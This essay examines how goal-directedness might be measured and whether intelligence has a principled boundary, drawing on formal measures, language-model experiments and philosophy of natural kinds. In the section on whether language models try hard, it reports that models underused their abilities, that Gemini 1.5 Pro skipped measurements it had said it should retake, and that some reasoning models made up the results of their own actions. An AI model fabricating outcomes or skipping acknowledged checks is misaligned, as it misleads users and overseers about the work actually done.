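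The measure has some sensible properties. A system scores zero if it behaves at random or can't affect the goal, and doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as one that always runs toward it, because random guessing predicts both equally badly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could distinguish the two.

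One test of the measure used a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns, where the player has to reach one corner without falling off a cliff while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. As the player's moves became more random, its score fell towards zero. When the goal was enlarged from one square to as many as four along each edge, the score for the official goal also fell, because a player is more likely to reach an easy target by accident. But the score stayed high when the computer searched for whichever goal fitted best, because the player was heading for the nearest squares of the enlarged goal, and a narrower goal described this better than the official one.

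The weakness of this measure is that it compares the goal description only with chance. Suppose someone releases a ball on the left or right side of a bowl, and it always rolls towards the bottom. If we treat the direction as a choice and the bottom as the goal, the ball scores 1 bit, as much as the perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues' method could also compare the goal description with a law of motion, and the goal description would then lose its advantage.

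MacDermott and colleagues discuss other limits. Any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the highest possible score if its own actions count as the goal, so they think measuring whether a language model pursues the text it produces would be uninformative. A low score may only mean that nobody thought of the right goal. Two nearly identical systems can also get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places.

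### Do language models try hard?

A system may fail at a task because it isn't good enough or because it doesn't make much effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and the model is capable of 17 cm. Its score is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

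The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent. To assess a model's capability, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and sometimes to build them step by step. While it built, there was a 20 per cent chance that a random action would replace its own and a 20 per cent chance that a piece of Wikipedia text would interrupt it.

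In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall a little short when they had to measure the blocks themselves. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, taller than any block could be.

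Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and mostly kept that order when tested on whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about a model. The score didn't simply follow ability, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models at the larger task that included it.

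These results concern models that developers have since replaced, and none of them reasoned at length before answering. Everitt and colleagues tried some that did, but those often made up the results of their own actions. A model could also score low because it is pursuing a different goal. Developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, and a model could skip measurements for that reason, much as a student may rush her homework because she wants to go out. The test also assumes that the model has the goal it was given, so even a working thermostat would presumably score 1.

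### Looking for the goal inside

Everitt and colleagues looked only at what models did. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also examined a model's internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15.

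The model chose the best available move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent of the time on the largest. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Given two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from text about games that keys are worth having.

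Arghal and colleagues then trained a separate small network to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The network was right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was much worse at finding walls. On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the grid reconstructed from these predictions. This suggests that the model often headed for the goal but represented the grid inaccurately.

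People need this sort of evidence to tell a system with false beliefs from one with no goal, but it is weaker than it first looks. Some of the matches may be luck, because on a nearly open grid two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal. The match rate was 88 per cent on the most open grids where the model made any mistakes, and 37 per cent in mazes, where only one direction is ever right. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, at about 87 per cent compared with 83 per cent. We would expect the opposite if the reconstruction accurately recorded what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced a blurred impression of the goal's position to a single square.

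They also tried replacing parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different position. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Altering the activity from which they had read the maps, one layer at a time, didn't change the moves. So the model's activity contains information about the goal, but the experiments haven't shown that the model uses that information in the form the researchers found.

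### What the answer depends on

Anyone applying these measures first has to decide where the system ends, which goals it might have, and what other description to compare with the goal-based one.

| | Where the system ends | Goals allowed | Rival description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Assumed | A chosen list | A chosen set of mechanical rules |
| Biehl and Virgo | Assumed | Any that fits | None |
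| McGregor and colleagues | Assumed | Any that fits | None |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A choice of variables | One goal or a chosen class | Chance |
| Everitt and colleagues | The language model | The goal in the instructions | Chance |
| Arghal and colleagues | The language model | The goal in the instructions | None |

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, focus on the choice of which goal to attribute to a system. Like a thermostat's behaviour, a mouse's path to some cheese fits several goals, since the mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat. With two mice, one may move away from the cheese because it can't smell or because it is trying to mislead the other, and accounting for such possibilities soon takes more calculation than any computer can do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be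 measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They are right about what a score shows, but how well a model fits can itself be objective, as Dennett said of the intentional stance.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general argument. They start from a common account on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts what it does to reach it. They argue that each of these depends on a frame, meaning a set of decisions that someone has to make before looking for an agent:

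- A man feeling his way with a stick may end at his hand or at the tip of the stick.
- Whether an action starts inside a system depends on which causes the observer includes in her model.
- A thermostat that has broken and always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, unless something rules out goals like that.
- A chess program that always answers the same position with the same move adapts to its opponent if any change of move counts as adapting, but not if only a change in its rules counts.

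Abel and colleagues call these decisions "arbitrary". They also say their argument is so far purely philosophical, with no proof and no formal definition of a frame.

Something can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. If a woman walks forward through a train travelling at 100 km/h, her speed might be 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both answers are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one to the other. People on the train and beside the track will also agree about whether she bumps into the man in front of her.

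Agency is like velocity in some of these respects. Once people have agreed on the system's edge, the possible goals and the rival descriptions, they can calculate the result. Two people who disagree about the van may discover that only one of them had thought of painted lines. But nobody has a rule for converting results from one frame to another, as we have for speeds. The choice of frame is also less free than it is in physics, where the carriage and the track are equally good. A frame in which a wall acts when a wrecking ball knocks it down is worse than one in which a bird acts when it flaps its wings. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention that Dennett's standard of predictive usefulness could become a rule for choosing. That rule would exclude the thermostat's fear of a wrong click, since assuming that fear gives us no new predictions. It might still leave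 several frames that work equally well, and the choice between those could fairly be called arbitrary.

Some facts about a system are also the same in every frame. If workmen close the road to the hospital, the van will either find another way there or stop at the barrier. If they repaint the blue line so that it leads to the airport, the van will either go to the airport or not. People who disagree about whether the van has a goal, or which parts of it to count, will still see it do the same thing.

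## Whether the line between intelligent and non-intelligent systems is principled

If workmen close the road and the van finds another way to the hospital, it does something a ball in a bowl can't. People who agree about what the van did may still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. To decide between them, we need to know what sort of line they are drawing between intelligent systems and the rest.

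### Four kinds of line

Some lines are sharp and real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the example of chlorine and argon. A chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, and no atom can have a number in between. Chemists discovered this line and could not have put it anywhere else.

A line can also be real but blurred. A tadpole has gills and a tail and mostly eats plants, while a frog has lungs and legs and eats insects. A tadpole doesn't become a frog at any particular minute, but the two differ no matter what anyone calls them.

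Other lines depend on a purpose, and they aren't arbitrary once people have said what that purpose is. Cooks count tomatoes as vegetables because of how they use them, though botanists call them fruit. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, give the example of city and country. People from New York City consider the town of Peekskill to be in the country, while Alaskans consider Fairbanks, which has about the same population, a big city.

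Finally, a line can be purely verbal. In English, aeroplanes fly, as birds do, but submarines don't swim. Russian has a verb that covers both swimming and sailing, but Russian engineers don't know more about submarines because of it.

We can often tell that a line is only a matter of wording when people who disagree about a case expect the same things to happen. Two chemists who disagree about whether a gas is chlorine or argon can test it with damp litmus paper, which chlorine bleaches and argon doesn't. No experiment would settle whether submarines swim, because people who disagree about it expect submarines to move in the same way.

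### Why borderline cases don't settle the matter

Thermostats and bacteria are hard to classify, and many people conclude from such cases that the line around intelligence must be arbitrary. Some philosophers have defended a general version of this inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Ellis holds that there can't be a smooth transition between two natural kinds, because people would then have to draw the border themselves. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought there would be "chasms" between genuine species. He saw only gradual differences between the species people actually named, and concluded that those divisions were conventional.

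Ellis is right that there is no exact natural border when a transition is smooth, but that leaves only the exact dividing point up to us, not which difference to divide by. A biologist who has to record the day on which each tadpole became a frog needs a rule, such as the day its front legs appear. Another rule might have done as well, but she couldn't just as well have divided the animals by whether they hatched on a Tuesday.

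A few hard cases are therefore compatible with a real line. They would count more against one if every case were hard. People's heights vary smoothly, and most people are near the middle, so nobody expects to discover a real line between the tall and the rest. To find out whether intelligence is more like height or like being a frog, we need to know whether its signs tend to occur together, and why.

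### Properties that keep company

The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds allows them to have blurred edges. He held that a natural kind is a group of properties that usually occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property has to be present in every member. Boyd's main example was biological species, whose members resemble one another because they interbreed, develop in similar ways and live in conditions that eliminate most unusual members. For example, very few people are taller than 2.5 metres, partly because the disorders that cause such growth also cause serious illness and often an early death.

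In tadpoles, one mechanism links several traits. Thyroid hormones make a tadpole's legs grow, its tail shrink and its gut change. Early in the twentieth century, biologists found that tadpoles without a thyroid kept growing as tadpoles, while tadpoles that ate thyroid tissue turned into tiny frogs early. Legs, lungs and an insect diet go together because the same hormones bring them about, so someone who sees the legs growing can predict the rest.

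Finding a natural kind is useful mainly because it lets us make predictions about its members. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts categories that support good inferences, such as water, dogs and hurricanes, with arbitrary collections. John Stuart Mill's example of a poor category was white things. Someone who knows only that an object is white can't predict whether it will melt, bite or go sour.

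Intelligence in people looks like one of Boyd's clusters. People who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others, and the same person can usually learn, plan, remember and explain what they are doing. Nobody has found a mechanism that explains why all these abilities occur together, the way thyroid hormones explain why a frog's traits do.

Chess programs plan better than any grandmaster but can't do anything else, so the abilities in the cluster don't always occur together. The cluster may exist only in animals, where one brain has to do many jobs. Language models are some evidence against this, because training on a wide range of text has given them many abilities together, including some that their developers didn't aim for separately. But that could be because people, who have the whole cluster, wrote the text.

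Intelligence may also be like jade, which turned out to be two minerals with one name. Yudkowsky and Soares already divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. If machines usually have one ability without the other, it may be better to ask about each separately than to ask which systems are intelligent.

Carl Craver doubts that mechanisms can make kinds fully independent of people. He argues that we rely partly on convention to decide where one mechanism ends and whether two mechanisms are of the same sort. An octopus and a human both learn by changing the connections between neurons, but their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. Whether they have the same mechanism depends on how much detail we include. Matthew Slater suggests ignoring the mechanism and asking only whether the properties stay together reliably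 enough for people to use them in explanations and predictions. That would be easier to find out, but it would give less guidance about new machines, since we wouldn't know whether they had whatever keeps the properties together in animals.

### Nuclear physics and chemistry

A comparison with physics shows how a line can be principled even though nothing changes suddenly when we cross it. Protons and neutrons in an atomic nucleus attract one another strongly at short distances. The energy of this attraction falls with distance roughly as

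e^(−r/a) ÷ r

where r is the distance between the two particles and a is about 1.4 femtometres. (A femtometre is a millionth of a millionth of a millimetre, and an atom is roughly 100,000 femtometres across.) The electrical energy between two protons falls only as 1 ÷ r. The table compares both energies with their values at 1.4 femtometres.

| Distance in femtometres | Nuclear attraction | Electrical energy |
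|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | about 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 14 | about 1/81,000 | 1/10 |
| 100,000 | about 1/10³¹⁰²⁵ | about 1/71,000 |

The nuclear attraction never reaches zero, but at the size of an atom it is so small that, written as a decimal, it would start with about 31,000 zeros. The electrical energy at that distance is still about 14 electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt). Chemistry therefore depends on electricity, and its energies are usually a few electronvolts per atom. Burning one carbon atom releases about 4 electronvolts, while splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million.

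The border between nuclear physics and chemistry has a physical basis, even though the same laws apply on both sides and no exact distance marks it. A chemist can treat the nucleus as a heavy speck with an electric charge and still predict how the atom will react, but nobody can explain what holds a nucleus together without the nuclear force. Someone could put the border at 50 femtometres or at 500, and no chemist would have to change a calculation.

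A few cases fall on the border between chemistry and nuclear physics. The nucleus of beryllium-7 decays by absorbing one of the atom's own electrons. Chemists can change its half-life by about one per cent if they put the atom in different surroundings, because the surroundings affect how much time the electrons spend near the nucleus. People may disagree about which subject this belongs to, but the case is no reason to think the two subjects are one.

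### What could play the part of range

Intelligence has a border like this only if some quantity becomes negligible on one side, where we could describe a system without mentioning beliefs, goals or reasoning and lose nothing that mattered. Each of the rival views suggests a candidate for that quantity.

Dennett's view suggests drawing the line by how much treating a system as an agent helps someone predict it. This doesn't help at all for a ball, helps very little for a thermostat, and helps a great deal for a chess program. The increase looks steep enough to justify a line. But the size of the benefit depends on which other description of the system she compares it with, so where the line falls depends on that choice too. If someone found a short mechanical description of a chess program, the program would move closer to the thermostat on this scale, even though it played exactly as before.

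On the behavioural view, the quantity could be the range of disturbances that a system overcomes. This range is small for the ball and much larger for Stockfish, but disturbances differ in kind. Stockfish can deal with any legal chess move but not with a power cut, while a bacterium can't play chess but can find sugar again after someone stirs the water. To put Stockfish and the bacterium on one scale, we would have to decide how much each kind of disturbance counts.

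For those who think an intelligent system must be able to get things wrong, a better candidate for the line is how far the system can be guided by things that aren't present. A bacterium compares the sugar around it with the level a few seconds ago, while a person may save for a pension she won't draw for thirty years. The biologist Michael Levin has proposed a similar measure, the "cognitive light cone", which is the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can work towards.

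Distance alone is not an adequate measure, although it is attractive because it resembles the range of a force. A thermostat with a calendar might lower the heating every August, but it would be no cleverer than one that worked by the day. According to McShea and Babcock, the dung beetle steers by the Milky Way at night. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, but the beetle uses it only to get away from the dung pile. It seems to matter how many different distant things could change what a system does, and in how many ways, but there is no accepted way to count these.

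If intelligence required life or consciousness, as some philosophers think wanting does, the line would depend on whether a system produces itself or feels anything. A hurricane is a borderline case of self-production. It forms an eye and a surrounding wall of cloud, which help maintain the airflow that sustains the storm, but it doesn't produce the warm ocean it depends on. Yet nobody thinks a hurricane is nearly intelligent, so even if self-production had a clear border, it might not be the border of intelligence.

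### Where the comparison breaks down

None of these candidates has been as successful as the range of the nuclear force, and the difficulty of measuring them is only part of the reason. Physicists can measure the range by firing particles at one another and seeing how they scatter, but they can also calculate it from the mass of the particle that carries the force. In 1935 Hideki Yukawa proposed that such a particle exists, and that the heavier it is, the shorter the range must be. A range of 1.4 femtometres requires a particle about 270 times as heavy as an electron. In 1947 physicists found one of about that mass, now called the pion, in cosmic rays.

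So two methods gave the range, and neither depended on where anyone wanted chemistry to begin. Intelligence has no such independent measure. Each proposed measure comes from a theory of what intelligence is, so anyone who rejects the theory can reject the measure too. If a behaviourist reports that a system overcomes twice as many disturbances as a cat, Searle can accept the number and say it has nothing to do with intelligence.

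The comparison therefore shows that people can't infer that the line is arbitrary just because the same physical laws hold on both sides of it and the change between them is gradual. But it isn't evidence that intelligence has a line of this kind. Anyone who thinks intelligence has one has to find the quantity and show that it falls steeply.

### Turing's atomic pile

In a paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) made a different comparison with nuclear physics. When a neutron enters an atomic pile, an early type of nuclear reactor, it may split a nucleus and release more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In a small pile, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out, but in a large enough pile it grows.

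Suppose each neutron leads on average to k others. If k is less than 1, one neutron produces a chain whose average total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

If each neutron in a pile produces k new neutrons on average, a chain started by one neutron will total 2 neutrons if k is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Once k is above 1, the chain can grow without limit. Enrico Fermi's team built the first pile in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. It could sustain a reaction once they added the 57th layer, which was much like the others.

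Turing suggested that minds may work in a similar way. He thought most people's minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea they are given produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a smaller number of people, one idea may set off a whole theory. He considered animals' minds very definitely subcritical, and asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

The comparison with an atomic pile describes a threshold, unlike the comparison with the range of a force. The nuclear attraction makes no difference to chemistry because it fades away at distances much smaller than an atom. In a pile, a very small addition changes what happens when it raises the number of neutrons that each neutron produces above 1. So a gradual increase in some ability could lead to a sudden change in results, and the line between intelligent and non-intelligent systems would then be sharp as well as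 real.

However, Turing's line isn't the one we are looking for, because it puts most people on the same side as animals. It is also hard to locate, because nobody knows how to count ideas, whereas Fermi could measure the neutrons as each layer went on and so predict when the pile would be ready. A program that keeps reading its own output can produce text for ever, but it isn't supercritical if it only repeats earlier text. Turing himself called the comparison a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

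### Minds and weather

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram thinks it is a mistake to look for a line around intelligence, because no bright line separates what brains do from what is "merely computational". In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2017), he explains that his Principle of Computational Equivalence implies that a very wide range of systems perform equally sophisticated computations. On this view, brains are no more sophisticated than many other things in nature, and he says it isn't so primitive to say that the weather has a mind of its own.

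The idea comes from very simple systems that can do surprisingly complicated things. One of these, called Rule 110, is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell becomes or stays black unless it and its two neighbours are all white, all black, or white except for the one on the left. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved that with the right starting pattern such a row can carry out any computation a computer can. Computer scientists call a system with this ability universal. Wolfram thinks that nearly every system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can do equally sophisticated computations. In *A New Kind of Science*, he admits that this is far from obvious to most people with traditional scientific training, but he expects it to seem almost obvious eventually.

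His view does include a line. A listener's notes on one of his talks, *[NKS] Wolfram* (2003), record that he described a threshold of computational sophistication and said that beyond it there is no essence of intelligence. The ball and the thermostat are presumably below this threshold, but Rule 110 is above it, along with people, so it isn't where one would expect the border of intelligence to be.

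Even if the principle is true, it is about what a system could compute from the right starting state, not what it actually does. Two identical laptops are equally universal, but if one is running Stockfish and the other a screensaver, only the first will win a game of chess. A storm could perhaps play chess too, if someone could arrange all its air at the start, but no storm has ever done so. Wolfram says that a lot of detailed history has made our brains and memories what they are, and this history may be what distinguishes a brain from the weather. The principle is a good reason not to define intelligence as complicated computation, but it doesn't rule out other definitions.

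According to the same notes, Wolfram thought there were interesting things to say about what distinguishes intelligent systems from merely universal ones, but he didn't expect them to produce a definition. He compared the problem to defining life. People recognise living things on earth by their shared ancestry, he said, and he couldn't find an abstract definition that would also work elsewhere.

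### Wrenches, rewards and reasons

Levin also rejects a sharp line, but people can test his alternative. He places systems on a continuum according to which methods of influence work on them. Someone has to alter a mechanical clock's parts to change what it does, but can change what a thermostat does by turning the dial, without knowing how it works inside. A dog responds to rewards, and a person may change her plans if given a good reason. Levin thinks we should find out where a system belongs by trying these methods rather than decide in advance.

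Levin's laboratory has tried this on living tissue. Each piece of a cut-up flatworm normally grows into a complete worm with one head. By briefly interfering with the electrical signals between the cells, Levin's team made pieces grow into worms with two heads. When the team later cut up these worms without interfering, the pieces also grew two heads, although nobody had changed their genes. Levin compares this to turning a thermostat's dial, because the cells went on repairing the body but worked towards a different shape.

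Levin's test concerns what happens when someone intervenes on a system, so people who disagree about the word "intelligent" can still agree about the results. It is less clear that the results form a continuum. No reward, however large, affects an ordinary thermostat, because nothing in it changes with experience. This looks like a difference in kind. Some animals may learn only a little, which would blur the edge, but there could still be a real line between things that learn and things that don't. Levin's list may therefore contain several real lines, and people could argue about which of them to call the boundary of intelligence.

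The test also needs care at the upper end. A language model often changes its answer when someone gives it a reason, which seems to place it near people, but it may also change its answer when someone only reverses the order of the options. To find out whether it responds to reasons, an experimenter would have to check whether good reasons affect its answers more than similar-sounding bad ones, and many people would do imperfectly on that check too.

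### No first mind

Dennett argues against a sharp line with a puzzle from the philosopher David Sanford. Every mammal's mother is a mammal. There can have been only a finite number of mammals, so if there have been any, one must have been the first. But the first mammal's mother would not have been a mammal. It seems to follow that there have never been any mammals.

Mammals exist, but Dennett thinks we should stop looking for a first one, since their ancestors changed so gradually that no mother and child were ever on opposite sides of a real line. He thinks the same is true of minds, so nobody will find the first creature that really believed something. Simple creatures had states that were only *sort of* beliefs, and over millions of generations these turned into the beliefs that people have.

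Dennett's argument rules out a line sharp enough to separate a mother from her child, but there is still a real difference between mammals and other animals. Mammals feed their young on milk, keep warm and usually have hair, so someone who discovers that an unfamiliar animal makes milk can reasonably predict the other traits.

The comparison with mammals also shows that a line can be principled with a natural kind on only one side. Sparrows, sharks and worms are all non-mammals, but they have little in common that mammals lack. Similarly, the ball, the thermostat and the hurricane can all differ in a real way from intelligent systems without resembling one another.

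### From no line to minds everywhere

Some people take the lack of a line between intelligent and non-intelligent systems as support for panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind, or at least some ingredient of one. If there was no first mind, they argue, then mind can't have appeared at some point in evolution, so it must have been present in some form all along, even in atoms. William James considered a version of this argument in 1890.

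In this simple form the argument fails, because a property can come in degrees and still be completely absent from most things. Mammals evolved gradually, so there was no first mammal, but rocks are not mammals to even a slight degree.

A better version of the argument applies only to consciousness. Panpsychists such as Philip Goff argue that whether a creature feels anything at all can't be a matter of degree, because a creature with even the faintest feeling feels something. This rules out a blurred line between conscious and non-conscious things. A sharp line seems just as hard to believe, because a difference of one cell, or even one atom, would have to separate a creature with feelings from one with none. If people are conscious and there is neither a blurred line nor a sharp one, everything must be conscious.

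Someone can reject either step. Turing's pile shows that a small addition can make a large difference for a good reason, though nobody has suggested a reason for consciousness as clear as the one for neutrons. Perhaps it can also be indefinite whether a creature feels anything, even if we can't imagine what that would be like. The argument doesn't carry over to intelligence anyway, because almost everyone would accept that intelligence can have a blurred edge, so we don't have to conclude either that the edge is sharp or that atoms are intelligent.

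McShea and Babcock come closer to panpsychism than most biologists, but they stop well short of it. They suggest that their field theory might cover human wanting, if a lasting state of the brain surrounds and directs the parts that think and move. They admit that this is speculative and that no positive evidence supports it yet. They take no position on whether anything without neurons wants things in the sense that people do.

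They also object to particular either-or choices, not to drawing distinctions in general. One such choice is between living things with goals and non-living things without any. They ask anyone who ties goals to life to explain why the two should have appeared at exactly the same moment. Enactivists can answer that nothing could matter to anything until there were organisms. But it is fair to ask this of people who define goals by persistence and plasticity, because some non-living systems have these too.

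McShea and Babcock replace the line with a scale based on how many levels of guidance a system contains and how many separate guidance systems run side by side. The ball has no internal guidance, a bacterium has a little, and a dung beetle has many layers, with separate systems for steering round obstacles, finding mates, growing and repairing itself. They compare this to the difference between a tent and a suburban house. Both keep out the rain, but the house also has rooms, the rooms have chests of drawers, and each drawer keeps its contents separate.

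McShea and Babcock grant that differences of degree could add up to something like the gap people see between living and non-living things. This concession is important, but a real gap also requires something that makes systems collect at the two ends and keeps them out of the middle. Cabins and caravans, for example, fill the space between the tent and the house, and builders could fill it more evenly if customers wanted them to. McShea and Babcock say that people should investigate the middle ground, which may turn out to be well occupied.

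### A real difference without a definition

In 2024 Wolfram and Yudkowsky spent about four hours discussing the dangers of AI. The blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) reports that Wolfram said he had long been used to computers being smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter too. This follows from his principle. According to another listener's post, *thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion*, Wolfram began by asking in detail what "wanting" is and whether people who use the word are treating machines as human. Later the two found more common ground by talking about which outcomes a system steers towards. One reader remembered Yudkowsky comparing himself to someone reporting a forest fire and complaining that Wolfram wanted a definition of fire first.

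Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another online supplement to their book. Someone caught in a forest fire will burn whether or not she understands the chemistry, and they argue that intelligence is likewise a real phenomenon even though nobody can define it precisely. They point out that humans have received 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the past thirty years and chimpanzees have received none. The supplement attributes this difference to something real about people that lets them do chemistry, fly to the moon and write novels, rather than to bias on the Nobel committee.

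Nobody needs a definition to notice a difference this large. But we can't tell from the prizes what the difference is, or whether it is just one thing. A person who grew up alone on an island wouldn't discover chemistry either. Chemists learn from earlier chemists and add a little, so their knowledge has grown for centuries. Chimpanzees also learn skills from one another, such as cracking nuts with stones, but their techniques build up very little. Turing's atomic pile may be a better model of groups than of individual minds. If each generation adds slightly more than it forgets, knowledge keeps growing, so a fairly small difference between two kinds of brain could eventually lead to 77 prizes for one and none for the other.

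Yudkowsky and Soares say that if a machine did world-class research thousands of times faster than people, someone might protest that it wasn't truly intelligent, and might even be correct under some definition, but the machine's effects would be the same. Their argument doesn't address questions about more than effects, such as a biologist's question of whether an octopus and a person solve problems in the same way.

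The history of fire also shows that people can be wrong about where a real phenomenon ends. For thousands of years people reasonably thought the sun was a fire, and nobody would have connected fire with a rusting nail. Chemists later found that burning and rusting are both reactions with oxygen, and that breathing supplies a similar reaction in the body. The sun's heat turned out to come from nuclear reactions, not burning. A good theory of intelligence might regroup systems just as much, for example by classing chess programs with thermostats, or flatworms with people.
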